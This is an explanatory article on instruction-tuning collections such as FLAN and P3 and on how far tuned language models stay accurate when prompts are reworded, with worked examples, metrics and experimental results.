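# Instruction-Tuning Datasets and Robustness to Prompt Wording: FLAN, P3, Super-NaturalInstructions and Their Tests

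## Instruction tuning, templates and robustness to wording

Instruction tuning is further training of a pretrained language model on many tasks, each presented as a written instruction with an input and the correct output. The aim is a model that follows instructions, including those for kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. People phrase the same request in many ways, so such a model is dependable only if its answers don't change with the phrasing. Prompt robustness is the degree to which a model's answers and accuracy stay the same when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning.

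A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust its parameters to predict a huge body of text, largely from the web. A pretrained model merely continues the text a user gives it, which is called the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave Google's 137-billion-parameter pretrained model, LaMDA-PT, the sentence "The dog runs." followed by an instruction to translate it into French. The model produced "The dog runs after the cat".

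Users of pretrained models worked around this by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was the answer they wanted. They could also put solved examples, called demonstrations, before the new item. Prompting with a few demonstrations is called few-shot prompting, and prompting with none is called zero-shot prompting. Instruction tuning instead changes the model so that it can follow a plain request. It uses labelled datasets that researchers had already built for translation, summarising, sentiment analysis and other tasks. The best-known instruction collections (FLAN, P3, Super-NaturalInstructions and Flan 2022) each recast between about sixty and well over a thousand such tasks as instructions. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists template variety among the core methods of three of the four.

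### One example, three prompts

A template is a fixed piece of wording with slots into which the fields of each example go. Take entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). A dataset stores each example as bare fields, such as these:

- Premise: Three children are playing football in the park.
- Hypothesis: Some children are outdoors.
- Label: entailment

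Three templates turn this one record into three prompts.

| Template | Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Premise: {premise} Hypothesis: {hypothesis} Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | Premise: Three children are playing football in the park. Hypothesis: Some children are outdoors. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | yes |
| {premise} Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "{hypothesis}"? | Three children are playing football in the park. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Some children are outdoors."? | yes |
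| If "{premise}" is true, is it also true that "{hypothesis}"? | If "Three children are playing football in the park." is true, is it also true that "Some children are outdoors."? | yes |

The first two wordings are from FLAN. The third is adapted from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), which introduced P3. P3 templates come in pairs, one for the input and one for the target, so they also set the wording of the answer. In the third wording, the label "entailment" becomes "yes", but another pair for the same dataset could turn it into "true".

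Write t(x) for the prompt that template t makes from example x, and y for the correct output. The model gives y some probability p(y | t(x)). Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity small:

L = the average of −log p(y | t(x)) over tasks, examples x, and templates t drawn from a finite set T

The loss on a single prompt is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct output a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 at 0.5, and about 2.30 at 0.1. The loss counts only the output, and Webson and colleagues note that their own model is not trained to produce the prompt. Real training runs also cap the weight of the largest datasets, which changes the average but not the idea. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, writes single-template and multi-template tuning as one objective, differing only in whether each dataset has one template or several.

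The objective rewards consistent behaviour across the wordings in T. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 under two of the three prompts above and 0.1 under the third. Its average loss is 0.84. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.63 under all three has the same average probability but a loss of only 0.46, because the logarithm penalises the one low probability more than it rewards the two high ones.

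### The argument for several wordings

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any one of them. Webson and colleagues stated the goal more directly, saying they wanted a model robust to the wording of its prompts.

If each dataset has only one template, every entailment example includes the sentence "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?", and no example from any other dataset does. During training, that sentence gives the model no more information than an arbitrary label would. An earlier model, T5, used prompts close to such labels. Its prompts for CommitmentBank, an entailment dataset, began with "cb", and Wei and colleagues describe such prompts as "mostly just a tag for the dataset". A model can reach a low loss by treating the English sentence as a tag too, and the loss doesn't distinguish this from using the sentence's meaning.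 A model that learns this way will have trouble with new tasks, which have no familiar tag, and with reworded requests for old tasks, which no longer match the tag it learned.

With templates, the same premise and hypothesis, with the same correct answer, follow several differently worded instructions. A response tied to one wording gives a high loss on the others, but all the wordings describe the same task. If training produces a way of processing prompts that depends on that task, one mechanism works for all ten wordings and has a fair chance of working for an eleventh.

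The argument depends on that condition. A model could instead learn the ten sentences as arbitrary labels for the dataset, since all ten occur with that dataset and no other. With billions of parameters, it has ample room to learn each one separately. The argument therefore also assumes that training finds the shared solution more easily than the ten separate ones, and only experiments can support that assumption.

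Some evidence suggests that training on varied templates makes models more robust to wording. *PAFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on fixed prompts leads to poor results on unseen ones, as the serial-number account would predict. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested the effect of template variety more directly. They tuned four pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, using either one template per dataset or all the available ones. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from tasks absent from training, using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a model's text and a reference text from 0 to 100. Under its worst test wording, the smallest Llama model scored 21.0 after training with one template per dataset and 36.3 after training with many, presented one per batch. The corresponding scores for the smallest Qwen model were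 30.8 and 44.9.

The same experiments also show the argument's limits. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, several of the multi-template methods significantly lowered the worst-case score. Across all the methods tested, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained at 40 to 57 per cent of performance. Sadrieh and Štefánik also computed each template's gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would reduce the loss on that template's prompts. The gradients of different templates pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). Yet on 57 to 64 per cent of the parameters, at least two templates had gradients of opposite sign. Different wordings of one task therefore seem to share much, but far from all, of what a model has to learn.

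### What training on a finite set leaves open

There are infinitely many acceptable ways to phrase a request, but the training loss only has terms for the wordings in the finite set T. If a model's answers to some wording outside T all became wrong while its answers to wordings in T stayed the same, its training loss would not change. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee any robustness to new wordings, and whatever robustness a tuned model has comes from the way training happens to generalise.

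Failures can depend on a single word. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested models on large numbers of paraphrased instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large, one of the models tuned on Flan 2022, by 28 per cent on average. The same edit raised the performance of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 per cent, so the difference in meaning between the two words probably doesn't explain both results.

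Instruction tuning does not always make a model less sensitive to wording. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that models tuned with the conventional loss were often more sensitive to rewording than the pretrained model they started from. With Llama-3-8B, this happened on every training dataset. Adding a penalty for disagreement between wordings may not improve agreement outside the training setting. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested such a penalty on two Llama models, and for both it gave the closest agreement of any method on validation data from the training tasks. On unseen tasks, however, it gave the smaller model the worst agreement of any multi-template method.

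Instruction-tuned models can be tested on held-out tasks, held-out wordings or held-out styles, and results from one kind of test are often quoted as if they answered another. A held-out task is one with no examples in the instruction-tuning data. Wei and colleagues applied this strictly. Before testing on entailment, they removed every entailment dataset from training, along with the paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. A held-out wording is an instruction phrasing that did not appear in instruction tuning, whether or not the task did. A held-out style is a kind of prompt absent from instruction tuning that differs in length, structure or layout, and not only in words. For example, a page of guidelines is a held-out style for a model tuned on one-line questions.

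Good performance on held-out tasks is only weak evidence that a model can handle new wordings. A held-out task usually brings new sentences, but its templates generally come from the same people who wrote the training templates, at the same time and with the same habits. In FLAN, for instance, classification prompts end with the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the permitted answers, in both training and testing. A good average over entailment prompts in this format shows that the model can judge entailment when asked that way. To measure the effect of rewording, an experimenter has to keep the task fixed and change the phrasing, preferably using phrasings written by someone else. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, did this with 319 instructions written by practitioners and found that unfamiliar but appropriate wordings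 consistently lowered performance. Webson and colleagues had already treated new tasks and wording as separate questions, each with its own experiments.

Style also needs its own test, because a collection can contain thousands of wordings in a single style. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their instructions were typically one sentence long, unlike the detailed guidelines that human annotators receive. Longpre and colleagues observed that most earlier collections used either zero-shot or few-shot prompts, not both, however varied their wording. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022), tuned models had trouble with instructions that varied in how abstract they were, especially on less familiar tasks. Robustness to wording also doesn't show that a model can do new tasks, since it might handle every rewording of a task it knows and still be unable to do a new one.

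### Measuring spread and consistency

Suppose two models each answer the same test under five wordings, with these percentages correct:

| | Five scores | Mean | Median | Best minus worst | Interquartile range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69, 70, 70, 70, 71 | 70 | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 55, 62, 75, 78, 80 | 70 | 75 | 25 | 16 | 9.8 |

The means are identical, and a median alone would put model B ahead. The models differ in spread, which is how much a model's score varies across wordings of one task. The simplest measure of spread is the best score minus the worst. The interquartile range is the difference between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, which for model B are 62 and 78. Webson and colleagues reported the median and the interquartile range.

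Each measure has a weakness. The gap between the best and worst wordings can grow but never shrink as an experimenter tries more of them, so a gap of 25 points over five wordings is not comparable to the same gap over two hundred. The interquartile range ignores the extremes, so one very bad wording in ten may not affect it. Gaps can also arise by chance. On a test of 100 items, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of between 4 and 5 points, so model A's gap of 2 points is not evidence of sensitivity.

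A large spread can also have causes other than misjudgement. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the gap between best and worst accuracy for ten small tuned models. On SST-2, where the answer is either positive or negative, the gap was 0.028 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 0.916 for a 7-billion-parameter one distilled from a reasoning model. The second model's worst score was therefore below 9 per cent, while random guessing would give about 50. The most likely explanation is that under some prompts the model wrote answers the scoring program could not read. Webson and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each permitted answer, though this hides a failure that a real user would notice.

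Mizrahi and colleagues argue that someone building a product around one carefully chosen prompt should care about a model's best score, while the model's developers should care about its performance over many wordings. The choice of measure can change how models compare. On one of their benchmarks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 under the best instructions but did worse on average. On a single task, the largest P3-trained model ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

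All the measures so far compare total scores, which can be equal even when a model gets different items right under each wording. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right under each of two wordings, but only 40 items are right under both. Then 30 items are right only under the first wording and 30 only under the second. The spread is zero, even though the rewording changed the result on 60 items.

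Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use two measures to show this: the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording, and the share it gets right under all of them. In the example these are 100 and 40 per cent. They paraphrased the questions, not a surrounding instruction, and had the models decode deterministically so that random sampling could not explain any change. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the factual benchmark TruthfulQA differed by only half a point between the original wording and a majority vote over all the wordings. But the vote gave a different verdict from the original for 16 per cent of the questions, and at least two wordings produced different results for 31 per cent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests, where models gave two or more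 different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of questions when they were paraphrased.

Sadrieh explains why total scores can hide much of the effect of wording. He compares the gap between the best and worst wordings' average scores with the average of the best-to-worst gaps on single items. The first can never exceed the second, and the two are equal only when the same wording is best, and the same wording worst, for every item. In the example of the 60 changed items, the first gap is 0 and the second is 0.6. In his experiments, an average of 54 per cent of the variability on single items came from how particular wordings combined with particular items, which no general ranking of wordings could explain. On two of the tasks, the share was above 70 per cent.

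Measures on single items can also mislead, because a model that gets an item wrong under every wording shows no variation in correctness. A very poor model can therefore appear perfectly consistent. To address this, Sadrieh also computes the variance over only the items that the model solves under at least one wording. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) takes up a subtler problem from earlier work, which is that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

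Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, avoid this with a measure of sensitivity that doesn't use the correct answers. It measures how mixed a model's answers to one item are across many rewordings, as an entropy scaled from 0 to 1. If every rewording produces the same answer, the sensitivity is 0. With three possible answers, an even split between two of them gives 0.63. A second measure, consistency, is how similar the mixtures of answers are for items of the same class. When they are similar, rewordings tend to cause the same mistakes throughout the class, and a better prompt may help.

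Measuring sensitivity requires no labelled data, which is useful to a developer checking a new application, but it has to be considered alongside accuracy. Errica and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct thirty wordings of each task description. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, sensitivity was 0.127 and the model scored 0.848 out of 1. On a seven-class task drawn from Web of Science, sensitivity was lower, at 0.043, but the model scored only 0.627 and was wrong more than twice as often as on TREC.

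## FLAN 2021: ten templates for each dataset

Wei and colleagues named their tuned model FLAN, short for Finetuned Language Net, and researchers now use the name for the training data as well. The collection combines 62 public datasets in 12 clusters, one for each type of task. Summarisation is the largest cluster, with 11 datasets, followed by translation with eight and entailment with seven. Other clusters cover sentiment, reading comprehension, coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing) and closed-book question answering, where the model gets no passage to consult. Longpre and colleagues later released a larger successor, the Flan 2022 collection.

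Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, 620 in all. They didn't share templates within a cluster, because datasets of the same type can still differ. One sentiment dataset contains film reviews, for example, and another contains Yelp reviews. These are three of the templates, without their lists of answers:

| Task | Template | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | {premise} Can we infer the following? {hypothesis} | yes or no |
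| Practical common sense | Here is a goal: {goal} How would you accomplish this goal? | one of two methods |
| Reading comprehension | {passage} Question: {question} Response: {response} Does the response correctly answer the question? | yes or no |

The fields don't always fit the slots grammatically. A template for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, puts a whole question after "Can we conclude that", which produces prompts containing "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship".

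Most of the ten templates state the dataset's original task, but up to three reverse it, a technique called input inversion. For a sentiment dataset, a reversed template asks the model to write a film review. A dataset may therefore have only seven wordings of its original task.

Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers in classification prompts because simply comparing the probabilities of those answers can give the wrong result. A model can divide its probability among many ways of saying yes, which leaves too little for the word "yes". Listing the options shows the model which words to use. It also makes the test easier than ordinary use, since people seldom include the permitted answers in a request.

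Each training example received one of its dataset's templates at random. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples per dataset, and examples beyond the first 3,000 did not increase a dataset's weight. Tuning the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used fewer than 2 per cent as many steps as pretraining.

### Testing on whole clusters of new tasks

Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters because training on one question-answering dataset might help a model with another and inflate its score, as Bosma and Wei explain in *Introducing FLAN* (2021). This required tuning a separate model for each cluster tested, so the published FLAN results come from several models, each trained with a different part of the collection left out.

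FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had demonstrations. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues used the FLAN template that scored best on a development set, a small group of labelled items kept for such choices. The choice of template could change which model scored higher. On Winogrande, a coreference dataset, GPT-3 scored 70.2, while FLAN scored 71.2 with the chosen template but averaged 67.3 over all ten.

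To test whether the variety of tasks mattered, Wei and colleagues held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, and tuned models on a growing number of the other task clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose from 49.9 with one cluster to 63.5 with seven, with no sign of levelling off. Tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but harmed those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. However, when Sadrieh and Štefánik later tuned a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, using one template per dataset, its average ROUGE-L score on unseen tasks rose from 5.1 to 47.9.

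Bosma and Wei concluded that FLAN had become good at following instructions in general. Some sample outputs support this. FLAN correctly changed its answer when the question about a film review switched from whether the critic liked the film to whether the critic disliked it. But when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. Translation made up a large part of the training data, so the name of a language may have been enough to trigger a familiar task. One failure can't establish that, but it is the kind of error to expect from a model that responds to only part of an instruction.

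### Training without instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks could explain FLAN's gains without the instructions. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labelled only with the names of the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". They tested both on held-out clusters. The scores below are averages within each cluster, with translation scored in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

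| Training prompts | Test prompts | Entailment | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

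The last row is the fairest comparison with FLAN, because the model gets the same kind of prompt in testing as in training. It still averages 8 points less than FLAN. Training on full instructions therefore improved performance on new tasks more than training on labels did.

The one exception is entailment, where the model trained and tested with dataset names beat FLAN by 4 points. That entire lead comes from CommitmentBank, one of the cluster's five datasets, where the dataset-name model scored 83.9 and FLAN averaged 64.1 over ten templates. This 20-point difference moves the cluster average by 4 points. FLAN's chosen template also scored 83.9 on CommitmentBank, so the ranking of the two training methods on entailment depended on which wordings of a single small test were averaged.

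This experiment shows that instructions help, but it doesn't show that several wordings help more than one. Wei and colleagues tested that separately.

### More templates or more datasets

For the template experiment, Wei and colleagues again held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, and tuned on seven other clusters. They used either one dataset per cluster or four (all of them if a cluster had fewer), with one, four or ten templates per dataset, which made six conditions. The smallest had seven templates in total, and the largest had up to 280.

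Going from one dataset per cluster to four raised average performance on the held-out tasks by almost 10 per cent. Adding templates had a negligible effect with one dataset per cluster and none with four. Wei and colleagues called this "striking", since they had originally meant the templates to prevent overfitting. They suggested that very large models may not easily overfit to a single task. By contrast, experiments on T0, a model tuned on P3, found gains from additional prompts.

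The ten templates include some inverted tasks as well as rewordings, so models trained with all ten practiced more tasks and still did no better, which makes the null result stronger in one respect. But adding datasets also added wordings, because each dataset had its own templates. Four sentiment datasets with one template each already give a model four ways of asking about sentiment. That may be why further templates made even less difference when there were more datasets.

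Wei and colleagues reported only average performance in this experiment, not the spread across test wordings. The stable average is evidence against severe overfitting, because every test prompt had a wording that was new to the model, and a model that had learned its one training template as an arbitrary label should have done badly on most of them. But extra templates could have raised scores on the worst wordings and lowered them on the best without changing the average. The experiment therefore shows that more templates did little for FLAN's average score on new tasks, but not whether they made FLAN more robust to wording.

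In later experiments by Sadrieh and Štefánik, the smaller models improved a lot under the worst wording, and less in their average and best scores. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 63.4 with one template per dataset to at most 67.3 with many. More training with one template per dataset didn't close the gap.

Spread alone can also mislead. When Sadrieh and Štefánik put all the templates for an example into the same batch, the gap between the best and worst wordings was smaller than with one template per batch, but mainly because the best score fell. FLAN's random assignment is most like another of their methods, which shuffles all examples and templates together. But their largest models had 8 billion parameters, so their results don't establish what the extra templates did for FLAN, which was 17 times that size.

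### Many rules or many examples

FLAN's collection grew by whole datasets, so the number of tasks, the number of examples and the range of subject matter changed together. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used an artificial task to vary the number of instructions independently of the number of examples. Each instruction was a rule for replacing the first occurrence of one string of letters with another. For instance, the rule "ss → tr" turns "mississippi" into "mitrissippi". They trained small models from scratch on a million examples and tested them on rules absent from training.

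The total number of examples was fixed, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules.

The kinds of rule mattered as well as their number. In one test, Zhang and colleagues restricted the training rules to strings with a regular pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"). The models could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less regular ones. Models trained on a mix of repeated letters, repeated sequences and mirrored sequences could handle unrestricted strings, provided there were more than 500 rules.

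Real collections also contain many more examples of some tasks than others. When Zhang and colleagues distributed examples unevenly, accuracy fell steeply for models trained on 1,000 rules, but those trained on 10,000 or more lost little. A test with Llama 2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, produced similar overall results. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. After training on few instructions, it succeeded only when the word was absent and the sentence had to stay unchanged.

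A rule in these experiments corresponds to a task in FLAN rather than a template, because different rules require different outputs. On that reading, the results are consistent with FLAN's finding that training on more datasets helped a model do new tasks. They can't explain why adding templates didn't help, because Zhang and colleagues gave every string-replacement rule in the same format. They could not observe whether a model trained on "ss → tr" would also follow a paraphrase such as "replace ss with tr".

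The argument for templates rests partly on the assumption that training on enough cases leads a model to a shared solution instead of many separate ones. In the experiment, this happened for string rules. But the threshold of about 400 comes from small models with no earlier knowledge of language. It can't be used to estimate how many wordings a large pretrained model needs, because such a model can already recognise many paraphrases before tuning.

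### The spread that remained

Wei and colleagues did not report the spread of scores across templates in their template experiment, but they did report it for the finished FLAN models, all tuned with ten templates per dataset. The table shows the mean score on several held-out datasets, the standard deviation across templates (after the ± sign), and the zero-shot score of the template chosen using the development set.

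| Dataset | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, chosen template | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank (entailment) | 64.1 ± 14.7 | 83.9 | 82.6 ± 4.4 |
| WNLI (entailment) | 61.0 ± 10.6 | 74.6 | 55.4 ± 11.0 |
| RTE (entailment) | 78.3 ± 7.9 | 84.1 | 79.9 ± 6.9 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 53.4 | 62.3 ± 2.4 |
| ANLI, first round (entailment) | 47.7 ± 1.4 | 46.4 | 44.2 ± 2.3 |
| PAWS Wiki (paraphrase) | 61.5 ± 6.5 | 69.4 | 66.2 ± 0.9 |
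| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 80.2 ± 3.1 | 82.9 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 94.3 | 94.8 ± 0.3 |

CommitmentBank has the largest spread across templates but only 56 test items, so each item is worth 1.8 points. The average score of 64.1 represents about 36 correct answers, and the chosen template's 83.9 represents 47. A score of 64 per cent on so few items has a standard error of about 6 points. The wording almost certainly made a difference, but the standard deviation of 14.7 is a rough measure of how much. RTE is firmer evidence because it has 277 test items and a standard error of about 2.5 points, and its standard deviation across templates was still 7.9. Training on ten templates per dataset left FLAN noticeably sensitive to wording on some new tasks, even when the same team wrote the wordings.

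The spread between templates can be small for different reasons. On IMDB, FLAN was right about 94 per cent of the time, which left little room for any wording to do better. On the first round of ANLI, it was right less than half the time under a typical wording, so its results there were consistent but mostly poor. The ANLI template that did best on 200 development items scored below the average on the test, so choosing a template didn't help there.

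Demonstrations reduced the spread on most datasets. In FLAN's few-shot format, the instruction appears with every demonstration and its correct answer, then again with the new item, so the demonstrations show what kind of answer a particular wording calls for. The average standard deviation fell in every cluster of datasets, but the standard deviation rose on seven individual datasets (WNLI, COPA, DROP, MRPC and all three rounds of ANLI). The average score also fell on all of these except DROP.

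The comparison does not isolate the effect of adding demonstrations to a prompt, because Wei and colleagues used them in both training and testing for the few-shot results. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried four demonstrations on pretrained models without tuning. For three of their four models, the average score was lower than after tuning with one template per dataset. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already strong, averaged 66.0 with demonstrations and 63.4 after single-template tuning. With demonstrations, its score under the worst wording was 46.9, slightly below the 47.7 to 48.5 that the best multi-template methods achieved.

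## P3 and T0: prompts written by many contributors

The Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, came from an open call to researchers, whereas a single team wrote all of FLAN's templates. When Webson and colleagues described the collection, 36 contributors from 24 institutions in eight countries had written 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. They worked within BigScience, a year-long open research project on large models and datasets. P3's makers call each template pair a prompt, so the prompt counts here are counts of templates. The average was 11.7 prompts per dataset, but some datasets have several parts with prompts of their own. In *PromptSource*, Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022) counted an average of 7.6 prompts per part, of which 5.6 stated the dataset's original task.

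### Writing the prompts

Contributors wrote the prompts with a tool called PromptSource. A contributor browses a dataset's examples, then writes a template in Jinja, a language designed for generating web pages, and immediately sees the template filled in with real examples. Jinja allows simple logic, so a template that asks for a paraphrase can skip every pair of sentences that don't mean the same thing. The contributor also records whether the prompt states the original task, writes further versions, and submits them all for other contributors to review.

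The guidelines set few limits on style. A prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. It couldn't require counting or numerical positions, so a model had to copy an answer from a passage instead of giving its location. Contributors could otherwise be formal or playful and put the fields in any order. Nayak and colleagues encouraged them to write at least five to ten varied prompts per dataset, partly to test whether variety in training makes a model more robust to wording. They also encouraged contributors to list the permitted answers in some prompts, whereas FLAN's classification prompts always list them.

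The table shows the key wording of a plain prompt and an unusual one for three of the datasets.

| Task | Plain prompt | Unusual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | "Do these two questions convey the same meaning? Yes or no?" | "I'm an administrator on the website Quora" ... "Can I merge these two questions?" |
| Is a proposed answer correct? | "Is that a correct answer? Yes or no." | "I am verifying the answers generated by an automatic system" ... "Should I validate this answer?" |
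| Answer a question that requires several facts | "Combine facts and answer this:" | "FINAL EXAM" |

The full Quora prompt presents the two questions as posts that an administrator can merge if they have the same meaning. The model has to infer that "Can I merge these two questions?" is a request to compare their meanings. FLAN's one-sentence templates seldom require this kind of inference.

### T0 and its held-out tasks

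Webson and colleagues used part of P3 to tune T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. They started from a version of T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output. T5 was pretrained mainly by masked language modelling, in which a model restores pieces of text removed from a passage. The version used for T0 had some additional training on ordinary text continuation.

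The tuning data covered 39 datasets and left out four types of task:

- entailment
- coreference
- sentence completion, which means choosing the most plausible continuation of a text
- word sense disambiguation, which here means judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

One model was therefore tested on all four, while FLAN's developers tuned a separate model for each cluster. FLAN's developers had also removed paraphrase datasets from training before testing on entailment, but Webson and colleagues kept them, arguing that a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions. One of them checked two entailment datasets by hand and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases.

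The four task types gave 11 test datasets. For each, Webson and colleagues reported the median accuracy and interquartile range over all of P3's prompts for the original task. They did not use labelled examples to pick the best prompt, because the result would no longer be zero-shot. T0's median accuracy matched or beat GPT-3's accuracy on nine of the 11 datasets, though GPT-3 is about 16 times as large. GPT-3's developers had published results for only one prompt per dataset.

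### From no prompts to eight per dataset

To find out whether more prompts in training make a model more robust, Webson and colleagues trained versions of T0 on the same datasets for the same number of steps. One version had a single prompt per dataset, which they chose at random from those for the original task. Another had all the original-task prompts, an average of 5.7. The main T0 model also had prompts for altered tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, which raised the average to 8.03. The untuned model provided the scores for zero prompts. These are the median accuracies:

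| Dataset | 0 prompts | 1 | 5.7 | 8.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC (coreference) | 57.69 | 56.25 | 63.46 | 64.42 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.71 | 57.22 | 58.80 | 60.46 |
| ANLI, first round (entailment) | 32.85 | 40.05 | 43.20 | 44.70 |
| ANLI, second round (entailment) | 32.90 | 38.20 | 38.60 | 39.40 |
| ANLI, third round (entailment) | 33.75 | 39.33 | 38.58 | 42.42 |
| CommitmentBank (entailment) | 33.93 | 50.89 | 64.29 | 78.57 |
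| RTE (entailment) | 51.81 | 79.24 | 74.91 | 81.23 |
| COPA (completion) | 55.00 | 87.50 | 91.69 | 90.79 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 27.73 | 33.27 | 35.20 | 33.65 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 48.85 | 93.00 | 95.88 | 94.71 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50.24 | 54.94 | 54.94 | 57.21 |
| Average | 43.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 |

When the number of prompts per dataset increased from one to 5.7, the median rose on eight of the 11 datasets and the interquartile range fell on seven. For the increase from 5.7 to 8.03, Webson and colleagues report that the median rose on nine datasets, although the medians they list rise on only eight, and that the interquartile range fell on eight. They conclude that more prompts per dataset consistently improve the median and reduce the variability.

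The figures support a weaker claim. Most of the improvement came from the first prompt, which raised the average median by 14 points, while going from one prompt to 5.7 added less than 3. Almost half of that smaller gain came from CommitmentBank, a very small test. Spread fell on seven of the 11 datasets, which is weak evidence because 11 tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads over a quarter of the time. The increase from 5.7 to 8.03 prompts doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the additional prompts introduced new tasks.

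The result for one prompt also depends on which prompts the random draw selected. Sadrieh tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on either the first or the third template in each dataset's list, and the average ROUGE-L scores differed by 8.4 points. That is much more than T0 gained from additional wordings, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Newer experiments generally support using more templates. Sadrieh took PromptSource templates for T0's 11 test datasets and gradually increased the number per dataset from one to an average of 6.3 for two small models. Both the average score and the score under the worst wording tended to rise, while the variance on single items fell. The exception was a Llama model that did better with two templates than with three. The third template had also given poor results when used alone, so adding a bad enough wording can do harm.

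T0's spreads would probably have been larger if the model had written its own answers instead of ranking the permitted ones. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored their models both ways on the same test datasets. For their smallest Llama model, tuned on one template per dataset, the best and worst wordings differed by 42 points when the model wrote its answers and by 14 when it ranked the permitted ones.

### More datasets

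Webson and colleagues also kept all the available prompts and increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55. The larger mixtures included many of the test datasets, which left five entailment datasets for a fair comparison. They report that the median rose on all five with each increase, but the interquartile range fell on only one of them with 49 training datasets and on two with 55.

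Their full results are less regular. When the number of training datasets increased from 39 to 49, the median rose on two rounds of ANLI but fell slightly on the third. It also fell from 78.57 to 71.43 on CommitmentBank and from 81.23 to 64.98 on RTE. With 55 datasets, all five medians were higher than T0's. Training on more datasets thus eventually improved performance on new tasks, but didn't reliably make it less dependent on wording. Webson and colleagues suggest one reason is that some prompts always did badly, so any improvement on the others widened the spread.

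### Two misleading spreads

GPT-3's developers had reported that it was 63.5 per cent accurate on RTE with one prompt. Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 with the ten prompts they had used for T0, one of which had the published wording. GPT-3 was 58.8 per cent accurate with that prompt. With the other nine, its median accuracy was 52.96 per cent and the interquartile range was 1.28 points, on a task where guessing gives about 50 per cent. Webson and colleagues took these results as a sign that T0 could be more robust than GPT-3 to prompt wording.

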